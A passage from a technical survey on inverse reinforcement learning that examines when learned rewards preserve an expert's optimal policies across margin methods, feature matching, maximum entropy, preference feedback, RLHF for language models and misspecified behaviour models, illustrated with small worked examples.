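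then λ is at least ρ, whichever consistent reward is the true one. For (1, 0.9, 0.9), ρ is 0.1. A learner who wants protection against imperfect optimisation should therefore look for a reward, on a fixed scale, under which every alternative falls clearly short of the expert, and falls further short the more it differs from the expert. This is a margin.

### Methods that maximise a margin

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell already suggested using a margin, by choosing the reward that best separates the expert's policy from suboptimal ones. Whether that reward is an interior point depends on the details of the method.

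Suppose a driver starts at one of three junctions, each with probability 1/3. From junctions 1 and 2 the driver can reach the near or the middle car park, and chooses the near one. From junction 3 the driver can reach the middle or the far car park, and chooses the middle one. The near, middle and far car parks have true rewards 1, 0 and −1. The learner looks for rewards n, m and f for these car parks, each between −1 and 1. A reward function is in the interior if n > m > f.

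**Ng and Russell's objective.** Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it as a linear programme. For each state, take the gap between the expert's action and the next-best one. Add up the gaps, subtract a penalty p times the total absolute reward (to encourage simple rewards), and maximise the result over the consistent rewards within the bounds. At the junctions the gaps add up to

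(n − m) + (n − m) + (m − f) = 2n − m − f.

Without a penalty, the maximum is at n = 1 and m = f = −1, where the sum is 4, compared with 3 for the true reward. Lowering m increases the gap at two junctions and reduces it at one, so the programme lowers m until the gap at junction 3 disappears. The middle and far car parks are then tied, and a driver who optimises this reward may go to the far one and lose 1. Adding the penalty doesn't break the tie. The solution stays the same if p is below 1, becomes (1, 0, 0) if p is between 1 and 2, and becomes (0, 0, 0) if p is above 2, and the two car parks are tied in each case. Ng and Russell's objective therefore doesn't guarantee an interior point, even when the feasible set has many.

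**The gap over a uniform policy.** In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggest choosing the consistent reward that maximises the expert's lead over a policy that acts at random. The expert parks in the near, middle and far car parks with probabilities 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the random driver with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. The lead is (2n − m − f)/6, which is Ng and Russell's sum divided by 6, so the solution has the same tie. The rule excludes rewards that make every policy optimal, as intended, but the expert can beat one bad policy by a wide margin and still tie with another. Kim and colleagues keep the rule in their 2026 paper and also propose requiring a positive shortfall for every action that no demonstrator takes. If a reward meets this requirement and the expert is optimal under it,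 the reward is in the interior.

**Strict separability.** Komanduru and Honorio minimise the total absolute reward while requiring every gap, instead of the sum of the gaps, to be at least 1. The 1 only sets the scale, since any reward with positive gaps can be scaled up to meet this constraint. For the car parks, this gives (1, 0, −1). Every solution is an interior point, so containment is guaranteed whenever a solution exists and R* has the assumed form.

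A solution doesn't always exist, because Komanduru and Honorio let the reward depend only on the state. They distinguish three cases:

- Some reward makes the expert's action strictly best in every state. This is the case their method handles.
- Some informative reward makes the expert optimal, but only with ties. Imagine a fourth junction where the driver can choose between the near and middle car parks and chooses the middle one. Together with junctions 1 and 2, this forces n = m.
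- No nonzero reward makes the expert optimal. (Constant rewards always do, so this should be read as no reward that distinguishes between policies.)

Komanduru and Honorio's programme has no solution when ties are forced, but the relative interior still exists. With the fourth junction, it contains the rewards with n = m > f, and containment holds for all of them if the true reward also has this form. Komanduru and Honorio exclude forced ties because the transition probabilities usually come from data, and even a tiny error in them can break a forced tie.

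Komanduru and Honorio also compared the two programmes on randomly generated problems, including 30 with five states and five actions and 30 with seven of each. Each learner estimated the transition probabilities from samples. They then checked whether the expert was still optimal under the learned reward with the true probabilities, which tests consistency but not containment. With enough samples, their method succeeded almost every time, while Ng and Russell's succeeded far less often. This would be expected if the older objective often produces ties, since a small error can make a gap of zero negative.

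**Maximum-margin planning.** *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) studies the same geometry for one-off decisions, such as the delivery routes of experienced drivers. It defines the "incenter" of the cone of consistent cost vectors as the direction that makes the largest angle with the cone's boundary. For the car parks, the incenter is (0.71, 0, −0.71), which has equal gaps. If the cone has an interior, the incenter is inside it, and a convex programme finds it by minimising the length of the vector, subject to every alternative being worse than the expert's choice by at least its distance from that choice. Each face of the cone comes from a demonstration, so the incenter is the vector that tolerates the largest errors in the data. Lazzati and Metelli propose another interior point, the centroid of the feasible set, with new environments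 in mind.

The circumcenter, an older idea of a centre, minimises the largest angle to any consistent vector. It protects against the worst possible true reward rather than against errors in the data, but Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues show that evaluating this worst case is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for all large problems.

They also show that maximum-margin planning, a 2006 method from robotics, is a version of the incenter programme. The required margin is the number of places where a plan differs from the expert's, much as in the condition for ρ above. Unlike the incenter programme, it permits slack, so a demonstration may miss its margin and incur a penalty. This lets the method handle inconsistent data but removes the guarantee of an interior point. If the penalty on the size of the reward is heavy enough, the best solution is a reward of zero. The user can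 still check whether the reward is in the interior. An alternative's gap is at least its required margin minus the slack, so if the slack is below every required margin, all the gaps are positive and the reward is in the interior.

### Feature matching and maximum entropy

Some methods use a reward mainly as a step towards a policy. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) say that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, but that its policy will perform nearly as well as the expert's under that reward. The algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it compares policies by their expected discounted feature totals. Each round, it finds the weight vector of length at most 1 under which the expert outperforms all the policies found so far by the largest margin, then adds an optimal policy for those weights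 to the list. According to course slides from the University of Toronto, it stops when there is no reward under which the expert significantly outperforms the policies found so far. The number of rounds grows in proportion to k log k for k features, according to slides from Brown University (2024).

With one feature per car park and a random driver as the starting policy, the rounds go like this:

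| Round | Weights (near, middle, far) | Margin t | Optimal policy under these weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.82, −0.41, −0.41) | 0.41 | near at junctions 1 and 2, either car park at junction 3 |
| 2 | (0.62, 0.15, −0.77) | 0.31 | the expert's |
| 3 | any that keep the expert level or ahead, including (0, 0, 0) | 0 | depends on the weights |

The table assumes that the optimiser breaks the tie in round 1 by choosing the far car park. Round 2 then produces an interior reward and the expert's policy. That policy joins the list, so in round 3 the expert can't outscore every policy on it, and the zero reward does as well as any other. If the optimiser had chosen the middle car park in round 1, the algorithm would have had a perfect policy and stopped there, with a reward that makes the far car park as good as the middle one.

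The rewards in early rounds need not even be consistent, because the expert has to beat only the policies on the list. The guarantee is that any policy with nearly the same feature totals as the expert has nearly the same return under every reward with weights of length at most 1, including the true one. Someone who uses feature matching should therefore keep the policy and treat the final weights as a by-product.

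Maximum-entropy methods do aim at a reward. They look for one under which the maximum-entropy expert, who is rewarded for randomness as well as for return, would most probably have produced the demonstrations. If the expert's policy takes every action with some probability, the model has an exact solution for each choice of V. With a noise level of 1 it is

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V(s') + ln π_e(a|s).

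Cao, Cohen and Szpruch characterise the rewards that lead to a given policy in this setting. Their formula has ln π_e(a|s) where the formula for the feasible set has the free term −A(s,a), so the expert's action frequencies determine how much worse one action is than another.

An exactly optimal expert doesn't fit this model. If the expert goes Left on 60% of trips and Middle on 40%, the fitted reward for Left is higher than for Middle by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, even though the two routes are equally good. Left is then the only optimal route under R̂, so containment holds but equality fails, although the expert demonstrated both routes.

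The other consequence is that no finite reward fits best when there are actions the expert never takes. Those actions have a log-probability of minus infinity, so the fit keeps improving as their rewards fall, and the learned reward depends on when the optimiser stops. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli similarly point out that likelihood methods in general implicitly choose whichever of the best-fitting rewards the optimisation algorithm happens to return.

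For the car parks, gradient ascent from a zero reward first moves in the direction (2, −1, −1), because the gradient is the difference between the expert's parking frequencies and those of a random driver. The lead over a uniform policy grows fastest in this direction, which produces the same tie at junction 3. With small steps, the middle car park moves ahead of the far one from the second step onwards, so a long enough run ends at an interior reward. Stopping early or penalising large rewards strongly can leave only a small gap at that junction. Containment then holds, but λ is small and a slightly suboptimal policy may park far away. So maximum entropy doesn't guarantee an interior point either, and a user should check the gaps before relying on the reward.

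### The reward that copies the expert

One interior reward can be constructed without optimisation. It is 1 for every state-action pair the expert visits and 0 for every other pair. The entries of an occupancy add up to 1, so no policy can have a normalised return above 1. The expert's return is exactly 1, and another policy matches it only if it also visits only the expert's pairs. Such a policy takes only actions that the expert takes in the same states, and those actions are optimal under R*, so containment holds. Kim and colleagues use this reward in a proof, as an example of a reward consistent with everything their demonstrators did.

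It even has a guarantee for imperfect optimisation. Suppose again that the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. A policy within ε of the best normalised return under the copying reward spends at most a fraction ε of its discounted time outside the expert's pairs. On the expert's pairs the true shortfall V*(s) − Q*(s,a) is 0, and elsewhere it is at most 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible return. Since regret is the sum of the shortfalls along the way, the true normalised regret is at most

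ε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 this is 100ε, because a single departure from the expert's path can lose all the reward that comes after it. The copying reward is also crude, as the cleaning robot shows. It is 1 for leaving and for cleaning, and 0 for waiting and for going back. A robot that goes back and forth without cleaning collects 2/3 of the expert's return, because leaving makes up two thirds of its discounted time, while a robot that waits in its dock collects nothing. Yet going back and forth is the worst of the three policies under the true reward.

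The copying reward contains no information about the expert's goals beyond what the expert did. Anyone who knows the expert's policy can therefore get containment in the training environment by copying it, and a more elaborate reward with the same guarantee is no more useful to a user who wants one optimal policy there. A learned reward is worth the effort when the learner can add knowledge that the demonstrations lack, as with the two lanes of one road, or when the user wants to plan in a different environment, where the copying reward can fail badly.

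## Choosing the kind of feedback to learn from

A learner can infer a reward by watching an expert who never errs, watching an expert who sometimes errs, asking a judge to compare pieces of behaviour, or asking the judge about gambles. These sources narrow down the true reward to different degrees, even with unlimited data, a known environment and a correct behaviour model.

### A test for whether the data suffice

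Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward and returns the data this reward would produce. The intended use is a second function g, which takes a reward and returns a result, such as the set of optimal policies. The source suffices for the use if, for every pair of rewards R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

With unlimited data, a learner ends up with some reward that produces the same data as R*. If the test is passed, it doesn't matter which one.

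Suppose a learner only asks drivers which of the three routes is worst. The rewards (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1) both produce the answer "Right", but Middle is optimal only under the first. So the answer doesn't determine the optimal policies, although it is enough for someone who only wants to avoid the worst route.

When g returns the set of optimal policies, the test requires that any two rewards that produce the same data have equal sets of optimal policies. Requiring only containment would be equivalent, because if OPT(R₁) ⊆ OPT(R₂) for every such pair, swapping the two rewards gives the opposite inclusion. To get containment without equality, a learner needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the data, such as taking one from the relative interior of the set of those rewards.

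An optimal expert who breaks ties arbitrarily doesn't fit this framework, because under (1, 1, 0) such a driver might always go Left or always go Middle. Skalse and colleagues therefore assume that the expert takes every optimal action at least some of the time. They note that this assumption does little harm if it is wrong. A learner who treats every untaken action as suboptimal will miss some optimal policies, but the policies it considers optimal will still be in the expert's optimal set.

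### What unlimited data determine

The table gives the results of Skalse and colleagues for rewards of the form R(s,a), ordered roughly from the least ambiguous source to the most. The results are for a learner that knows the noise level β. Without it, the learner can't determine the scale of the reward either, but this doesn't affect the optimal policies.

| Data source | What the data leave open | Do they determine the optimal policies? |
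| --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | nothing | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | potential shaping with the same Φ in every start state | yes |
| Preferences over lotteries of full trajectories | the same shaping, and positive scaling | yes |
| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy expert | any potential shaping | yes |
| A policy that takes every optimal action | any optimality-preserving transformation | yes |
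| Trajectories from that policy | also most of the reward in unvisited states | yes, from the start distribution |
| One optimal policy | also whether untaken actions are optimal | no, but an interior reward gives containment |
| Noiseless comparisons | in some environments, any change that keeps the order | not in general |

Full trajectories also don't determine the reward in states that no policy can reach from a starting state, whether a judge compares the trajectories or an expert produces them.

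The first row is surprising because a comparison seems to give only a relative answer. But the fragments may include an empty one, whose return is 0. If P is the probability that the judge prefers a single step to the empty fragment, then

R(s,a) = (1/β) ln(P / (1 − P)).

At β = 1, a judge who prefers the step to nothing 73% of the time reveals that the step's reward is 1. People may find it hard to say whether a step is better than nothing, and they usually compare fragments of equal length.

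Most sources of feedback are enough to recover the expert's set of optimal policies, because many changes to the reward leave that set unchanged. Combining two sources leaves less ambiguity about the reward than either does alone if each rules out reward functions that the other allows. However, Skalse and colleagues find that most sources have similar ambiguities as long as the environment stays the same.

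### What an expert's mistakes reveal

A perfect cleaning robot always leaves its dock. This shows that waiting is no better than leaving, but not how much worse it is. A Boltzmann-rational robot at β = 1 leaves about 62% of the time and waits 38%. The log of the ratio, ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.5, is the shortfall of waiting, meaning how much lower its value is than that of leaving. The action frequencies in each state give all the shortfalls in this way, and the shortfalls determine the reward up to potential shaping.

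Mistakes also reveal ties that a perfect driver can hide. If the true rewards for Left, Middle and Right are (1, 1, 0), a Boltzmann-rational driver at β = 1 goes Left 42% of the time, Middle 42% and Right 16%. The equal frequencies show that Left and Middle are tied, so the learner can establish that the learned and true sets of optimal policies are equal, not just that one contains the other.

A maximum-entropy expert leaves the same ambiguity. The rewards that fit such an expert differ only in the choice of V, and changing V amounts to potential shaping. Kang traces this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends identification results of this kind from finite environments to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones.

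Setting V to zero in the formula leaves just the logarithm of the expert's own policy, ln π_e(a|s). Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that this reward gives the true difference in return between any two policies. The cleaning robot with β = 1 illustrates this:

| Policy | True return | Return under ln π_e |
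| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave, then clean forever | 3 | −0.61 |
| Wait forever | 2 | −1.61 |
| Leave and return, over and over | 0 | −3.61 |

Every return falls by 3.61, so their ranking and the gaps between them are correct, even though this robot waits 45% of the time it is in the dock. A learner could recover the best policy from such an expert without seeing anyone follow that policy. This holds only if the transition probabilities and discount factor are the same as when the expert acted.

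Van der Laan and colleagues also consider what happens when some actions become unavailable. Suppose the true rewards for Left, Middle and Right are 1, 0.5 and 0. A perfect driver always goes Left, so we can't learn from its choices which of the other two is better when Left is closed. A noisy driver goes Middle more often than Right, so we can infer that Middle is better.

Someone who needs the reward itself has to determine the shaping term. Kang describes the standard method in economics, which assumes that the reward of one "anchor" action in each state is known. In a classic study of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost is part of the model. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise this by assuming that the average reward under some reference policy is known. Neither assumption is needed to find optimal policies in the same environment, because a wrong anchor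 reward changes the shaping term but not the optimal policies.

A more sophisticated algorithm can't remove the ambiguity. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and is designed to separate the reward from the shaping term. Kang shows that, with deterministic transitions, even a perfect solution reveals only ln π_e. Separating the reward requires further assumptions, including that the reward depends only on the state.

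### A gamble that a ranking cannot settle

Noiseless comparisons are the exception among the feedback sources. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a gamble gives 0 or x with equal probability. The reward comes after the outcome is known, and a judge compares the outcomes.

| x | Judge's ranking | Value of the gamble | Optimal action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | win, safe, loss | 1.5 | gamble |
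| 1.5 | win, safe, loss | 0.75 | safe |

The ranking is the same in both cases, but no policy is optimal in both. A learner who infers x = 1.5 when x is actually 3 chooses the safe action and loses 0.5 on average, and further ranking would not correct the mistake.

The problem comes from randomness in the environment. Without it, a deterministic policy produces a single trajectory from each start state, so a ranking of full trajectories is enough to find the best policies. Skalse and colleagues also give an environment in which a noiseless ranking of fragments determines the reward up to scale. It has one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice gives the same return as taking the second once, and this tie fixes the ratio of the rewards.

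One remedy is to ask the judge, before anyone knows the outcome, whether they prefer the gamble to the safe payment. If they do, the gamble is optimal. More generally, we can infer the sizes of rewards from the odds at which a judge is indifferent between lotteries. A judge for whom x = 3 is indifferent between the safe payment and a one-in-three chance of winning. For x = 1.5, the chance has to be two in three. A single demonstration by an optimal expert would also identify the optimal choice here, unless x is exactly 2.

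Noise in the comparisons is another remedy. A Bradley–Terry judge with β = 1 prefers the safe payment to the loss 73% of the time. It prefers the win to the safe payment 88% of the time if x = 3, but only 62% if x = 1.5. The gamble is optimal when the win beats the safe payment by more than the safe payment beats the loss, so the percentages show that it is optimal if x = 3 but not if x = 1.5.

### Why the form of the noise matters

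This works only because the judge makes more mistakes when the gap is small. Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of noise lack this property. If a judge errs on one comparison in ten whatever the gap, the learner can infer only how the outcomes rank, not how far apart they are.

Even if the judge's mistakes depend on the gap in reward, the learner must know how they depend on it. Suppose the chance of winning is one in four and x = 3.6, so the gamble is worth 0.9 and the safe action is optimal. Suppose also that the judge's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The judge then prefers the safe payment to the loss 84.1% of the time, and the win to the safe payment 99.5% of the time. A learner who assumes Bradley–Terry noise converts these frequencies into gaps of 1.67 and 5.36, when the true gaps are 1 and 2.6. The gamble then appears to be worth (1.67 +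 5.36)/4 = 1.76, more than the 1.67 of the safe action, so containment fails.

Two papers from 2026 examine what happens when the learner doesn't assume a fixed form of noise. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), judges may have default leanings and may pay more attention to some pairs than to others. For any reward, some set of defaults reproduces the observed frequencies exactly. Even without defaults, if attention can vary freely from pair to pair, every reward that puts the compared items in the right order fits the data. The same ambiguity arises with noiseless comparisons, and according to the paper, neither more data of this kind nor a larger reward model removes it.

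*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models each item's perceived value as normally distributed, with its own mean and spread. The win, the safe payment and the loss then have six unknowns in total, but comparing them gives only three probabilities. The paper therefore also collects judgements of whether an item exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. If an item has mean m and spread s, the probability that it exceeds a threshold t determines (m − t)/s. Two thresholds give two equations, which can be solved for m and s. I expect this would take little extra effort where people already give ratings.

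### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that judges compare the total reward in each fragment, called its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that judges compare regret instead. A fragment's regret is the sum of the shortfalls V*(s) − Q*(s,a) of its actions. Suppose a delivery van gets a reward of −1 for every step until it arrives. Two steps towards the destination and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, but only the steps away have regret.

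Their main theorem covers any regret model in which the judge prefers the fragment with lower regret more than half the time and is evenly split when the regrets are equal. Given infinitely many preferences over all pairs of fragments of some fixed length, any best-fitting reward and discount factor have exactly the same set of optimal policies as the true ones, whether or not the preferences are noisy.

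A fragment has zero regret if all its actions are optimal, and positive regret otherwise, so the highest-ranked fragments are exactly those made of optimal actions. Two rewards that produce the same preferences have the same highest-ranked fragments, and therefore the same optimal actions in every state.

Knox and colleagues prove that partial return has no such guarantee. One of their counterexamples is a gamble like the one above. Another involves no chance. Suppose a shortcut takes one step with a reward of −2, while a detour takes two steps. A noiseless judge who compares single steps prefers a detour step to the shortcut whether the reward for each detour step is −0.5 or −1.5. The whole detour totals −1 in the first case and −3 in the second, so it is the better route only in the first.

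Noise doesn't fully solve this problem if the fragments have equal lengths. Noisy comparisons would show that a detour step costs 1.5 less than the shortcut, but costs of 0.5 and 2 fit this as well as costs of 2 and 3.5. The two-step detour is better in the first case (1 against 2) and worse in the second (4 against 3.5). Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policies are optimal when all trajectories have the same length, but it can when a policy can end the task early. Single-step comparisons also contain no information about the discount factor.

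Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by asking subjects recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge a van's movements on a 10 × 10 grid. The van gained 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with small costs and bonuses along the way. The subjects first learned these rewards as dollar amounts and practised driving the van. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects.

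The regret model predicted the preferences better than the partial return model, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Guessing had a loss of 0.69. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the fragment that improved the van's position more. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when the training sets were small, but with large training sets, the rewards learned with both models always did.

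These results support the regret model, but the task had no randomness, so they don't test the gamble. If x = 3, a judge who follows the regret model prefers a losing gamble over a safe payment of 1, because gambling was the right decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the question is asked. The regret model also assumes that judges can recognise optimal behaviour, and it takes more computation to fit, because it requires computing V* for each candidate reward. The researchers used an approximation to avoid this computation.

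A learner who wrongly assumes that preferences depend on partial return may still recover the optimal policies. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites a 2024 result that fitting the partial-return model to regret-based preferences yields the optimal advantage function, Q*(s,a) − V*(s). This is the true reward after potential shaping with Φ = V*, so it has the same optimal policies. However, the learned function may be off by an unknown constant, which can change the optimal policies in tasks that can end early. When the researchers added preferences that help to determine the constant, the partial-return model produced near-optimal behaviour more often on all of their datasets.

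### Comparisons for training language models

Developers of language models often learn a reward r(x,y) for a response y to a prompt x from people's comparisons of responses. They then train the model to maximise this reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref. The penalty is α times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the optimal policy:

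π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/α) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Adding a term f(x) that depends only on the prompt to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/α), so the policy stays the same. The Bradley–Terry probabilities don't change either, because the rewards of both responses to a prompt change by the same amount. If the comparisons link all the responses to each prompt and the noise level is known, they determine the reward up to such a term, and adding such a term is the only change to the reward that leaves the trained policy the same.

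*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) groups rewards that differ only by a term depending on the prompt into classes, and proves that each class contains exactly one reward of the form α ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). This lets developers fit the policy to the comparisons without first learning a separate reward. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) proves that prompt-only terms also leave the optimal policy unchanged when an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the analysis to responses built step by step with discounting, where the optimal Q-function is α ln(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the text so far.

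The penalty makes training more sensitive to the reward in other respects. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, one has a reward 1 higher than the other, and α = 1. The trained model then picks the better response 73% of the time. Doubling the rewards raises this to 88%, although it would make no difference without the penalty. With the penalty, the single optimal policy depends on the size of every gap between rewards, so knowing which response is best isn't enough to determine it.

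How much better one response is than another also matters when a model can't give the best response to every prompt. Suppose developers must choose between a version that is better at medical questions and one that is better at poetry. Two people may agree on the better response to every prompt but disagree about which improvement matters more. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) uses this kind of case to prove that no method based only on which response is better can always select the best available policy. Asking people how much they would pay for the better response solves the problem in the paper's model, because the answers put all the prompts on a common scale.

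*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a further ambiguity that arises from pooling many judges. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A by 1 and 30% prefer B by 5. With Bradley–Terry noise at β = 1, A wins about 51% of comparisons. It would win just as often if everyone preferred A by 0.055. But B has the higher average reward in the first population, by 0.8, while A has the higher average in the second. A learner who sees only the pooled win rate can't tell these populations apart, so such data don't determine a single true reward well unless the learner also knows how judges differ.

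## When the expert is imperfect or wrongly modelled

Real people have habits, false beliefs and lapses of attention, so a learner's model of their behaviour is always at least slightly wrong. Whether containment still holds depends on which part of the model is wrong. A learner can badly misjudge how noisy a driver is and still find the best routes, but even a small error in the discount factor can mean that containment is no longer guaranteed.

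### Which errors are harmless

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines what it means for a behaviour model to tolerate an error. Suppose the learner assumes that the expert follows rule f, while the expert really follows rule g. Each rule takes a reward and returns a policy. The learner observes g(R*) and, with unlimited data, settles on a reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R*). The model f is robust to misspecification with g if it meets four conditions:

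- If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal policies.
- f can produce every policy that g can produce. (Otherwise the learner might see behaviour that its model treats as impossible, and the outcome would depend on the details of the algorithm.)
- If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal policies, so the learner would succeed if its model were right.
- f and g are different.

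The first condition is the most important. A stricter version of the definition requires R₁ and R₂ to rank all policies in the same order. The table shows which errors each standard model is robust to under the two versions, provided that the learner has the right transition probabilities and discount factor.

| Assumed expert | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
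| --- | --- | --- |
| Boltzmann-rational | any, if the expert takes every action sometimes and the most frequent actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones | a wrong noise level β |
| Maximum-entropy | a wrong weight on entropy, and others with no simple description | a wrong weight on entropy |
| Exactly optimal, taking every optimal action | none | none |

A learner who models the expert as Boltzmann-rational can identify the optimal policies even when the model is wrong. Suppose the routes Left, Middle and Right have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a driver takes the best route on 80% of trips and each of the others on 10%. A learner who assumes Boltzmann noise with β = 1 infers that Middle and Right have equal rewards and that Left's is higher by ln 8 ≈ 2.1. Both the tie and the size of the gap are wrong, but Left is still the only optimal route. If the driver is Boltzmann-rational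 and the learner only has the wrong β, all the inferred gaps are too large or too small by the same factor, so the learner also ranks all the routes correctly.

The model fails when the expert's most frequent action isn't the best one, which can happen even with a maximum-entropy expert. Suppose a driver can take a motorway, which earns 1 and ends the trip, or turn into an old town for no immediate reward and then choose among ten streets that each earn 0.8. With γ = 0.9 the town is worth 0.72, so the motorway is better. But a maximum-entropy driver gets a bonus for having ten equally good options, and with a noise level of 1 enters the town 86% of the time. A learner who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the town is better by 1.8, and a policy trained on this reward loses 0.28 per trip compared with taking the motorway.

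A learner that assumes an exactly optimal expert treats every action it sees as optimal. If a driver goes Right once by mistake, Right becomes optimal under R̂ and containment fails. The theorem behind the last row of the table concerns equality, which is a little stricter than most users need. If Left and Right are equally good but the expert always goes Left, equality fails even though containment holds.

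### A wrong discount factor or transition model

None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, though the discount factor result requires an environment where actions affect what happens next. Suppose a driver can stop now for a reward of 1, or wait one step for no reward and then receive 1. The driver's discount factor is 0.9, so waiting is worth 0.9 and stopping is better. The learner wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.5. If it already knows the rewards for stopping and for the waiting step, it must infer a later reward of 1.8 to give waiting a value of 0.9. A policy trained on this reward with the correct discount factor will wait, because waiting appears to be worth 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, more than the 1 for stopping.

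If the learner instead plans with its own wrong discount factor, waiting is worth 0.9 again and the policy correctly stops. This isn't a success under the theorem, which compares both rewards under a single discount factor. For optimal and Boltzmann-rational experts, the two errors always cancel, because the plan consists of the actions the expert takes most often. The learner then gains nothing from the reward that it couldn't have got by imitation.

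In the example, an assumed discount factor of 0.89 would have done no harm. But the theorem covers errors of any size, because a learner usually has less information about the rewards than this one had. Its data leave potential shaping undetermined, so it may add γ₁Φ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward, where γ₁ is its assumed discount factor. If the true discount factor is γ₂, this is harmless shaping plus an extra term, (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s'). The data don't limit the size of Φ, so the extra term can outweigh everything else even if γ₁ and γ₂ are almost the same.

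The expert is often the one who is wrong about the transitions. Suppose a main road earns 1.2, and a shortcut earns 2 when it is open and 0 when it is flooded. The shortcut floods on one day in ten, but the driver believes it floods on half of all days and therefore takes the main road. A learner who assumes that the driver knows the true odds infers that an open shortcut earns at most 1.2/0.9 ≈ 1.33. The trained policy therefore also avoids the shortcut and loses 0.6 per trip on average. No choice of planning model makes the errors cancel here, because the driver's own policy is suboptimal.

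### When the behaviour model is almost right

No model of human behaviour can be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct one gives a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one negative and one positive result on this question. In both, the reward depends on a parameter vector θ, and the learner picks the θ under which its assumed policy π̃ makes the demonstrations most likely. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence from the true policy π_e to π̃.

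The negative result applies to environments with continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any dataset, any assumed model and any tolerance, there is a demonstrator whose policy stays within that tolerance of the model in every state and for every θ, yet the squared error in the learned θ is more than half the largest possible. The result does not depend on unlikely demonstrations, since each recorded action is the one this demonstrator is most likely to take. The construction raises the demonstrator's probability density only in a tiny region around each recorded action. This barely affects the divergence from the model, but it can make a completely different θ the true one.

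Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice, because its biases have to line up with the exact actions in the dataset. Their positive result excludes it by assuming that both policies are strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, this means that the log-probability of each action, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. In that case

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E_s[KL(π_e ‖ π̃)],

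where the left side averages over datasets and the right side averages over the states the demonstrator visits, at the true θ. Halving the error in the model halves the bound. Log-concavity rules out preferences that reverse twice: if raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it, but in their experiments, with simulated biases in grid worlds and with simulated and human data in the game Lunar Lander, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the reward.

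Hong and colleagues apply the bound to demonstrators who are short-sighted or have false beliefs about transitions, the same errors that the robustness theorems don't allow. The results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that a single θ fits the data best, which removes the freedom to add shaping. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* objects that this assumption fails in most real problems, and that the distance between parameters is a poor measure of error because a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders.

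That paper has its own result about small errors, which uses a distance that ignores the scale of the reward. A behaviour model tolerates small changes in the observed policy exactly when rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. None of the three standard models has this property. For example, a Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 1 who values Left at 0.02 and Right at 0 goes Left 50.5% of the time. If the observed rate is 49.5% instead, the learner infers that Right is better. Containment fails, and the scale-free distance between the two rewards is as large as it can be, yet the driver loses only 0.02 per trip. Hong and colleagues' measure would count this as a small error, which is more sensible in this example for a user who cares about regret in the original units.

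### Why behaviour alone cannot separate reward from irrationality

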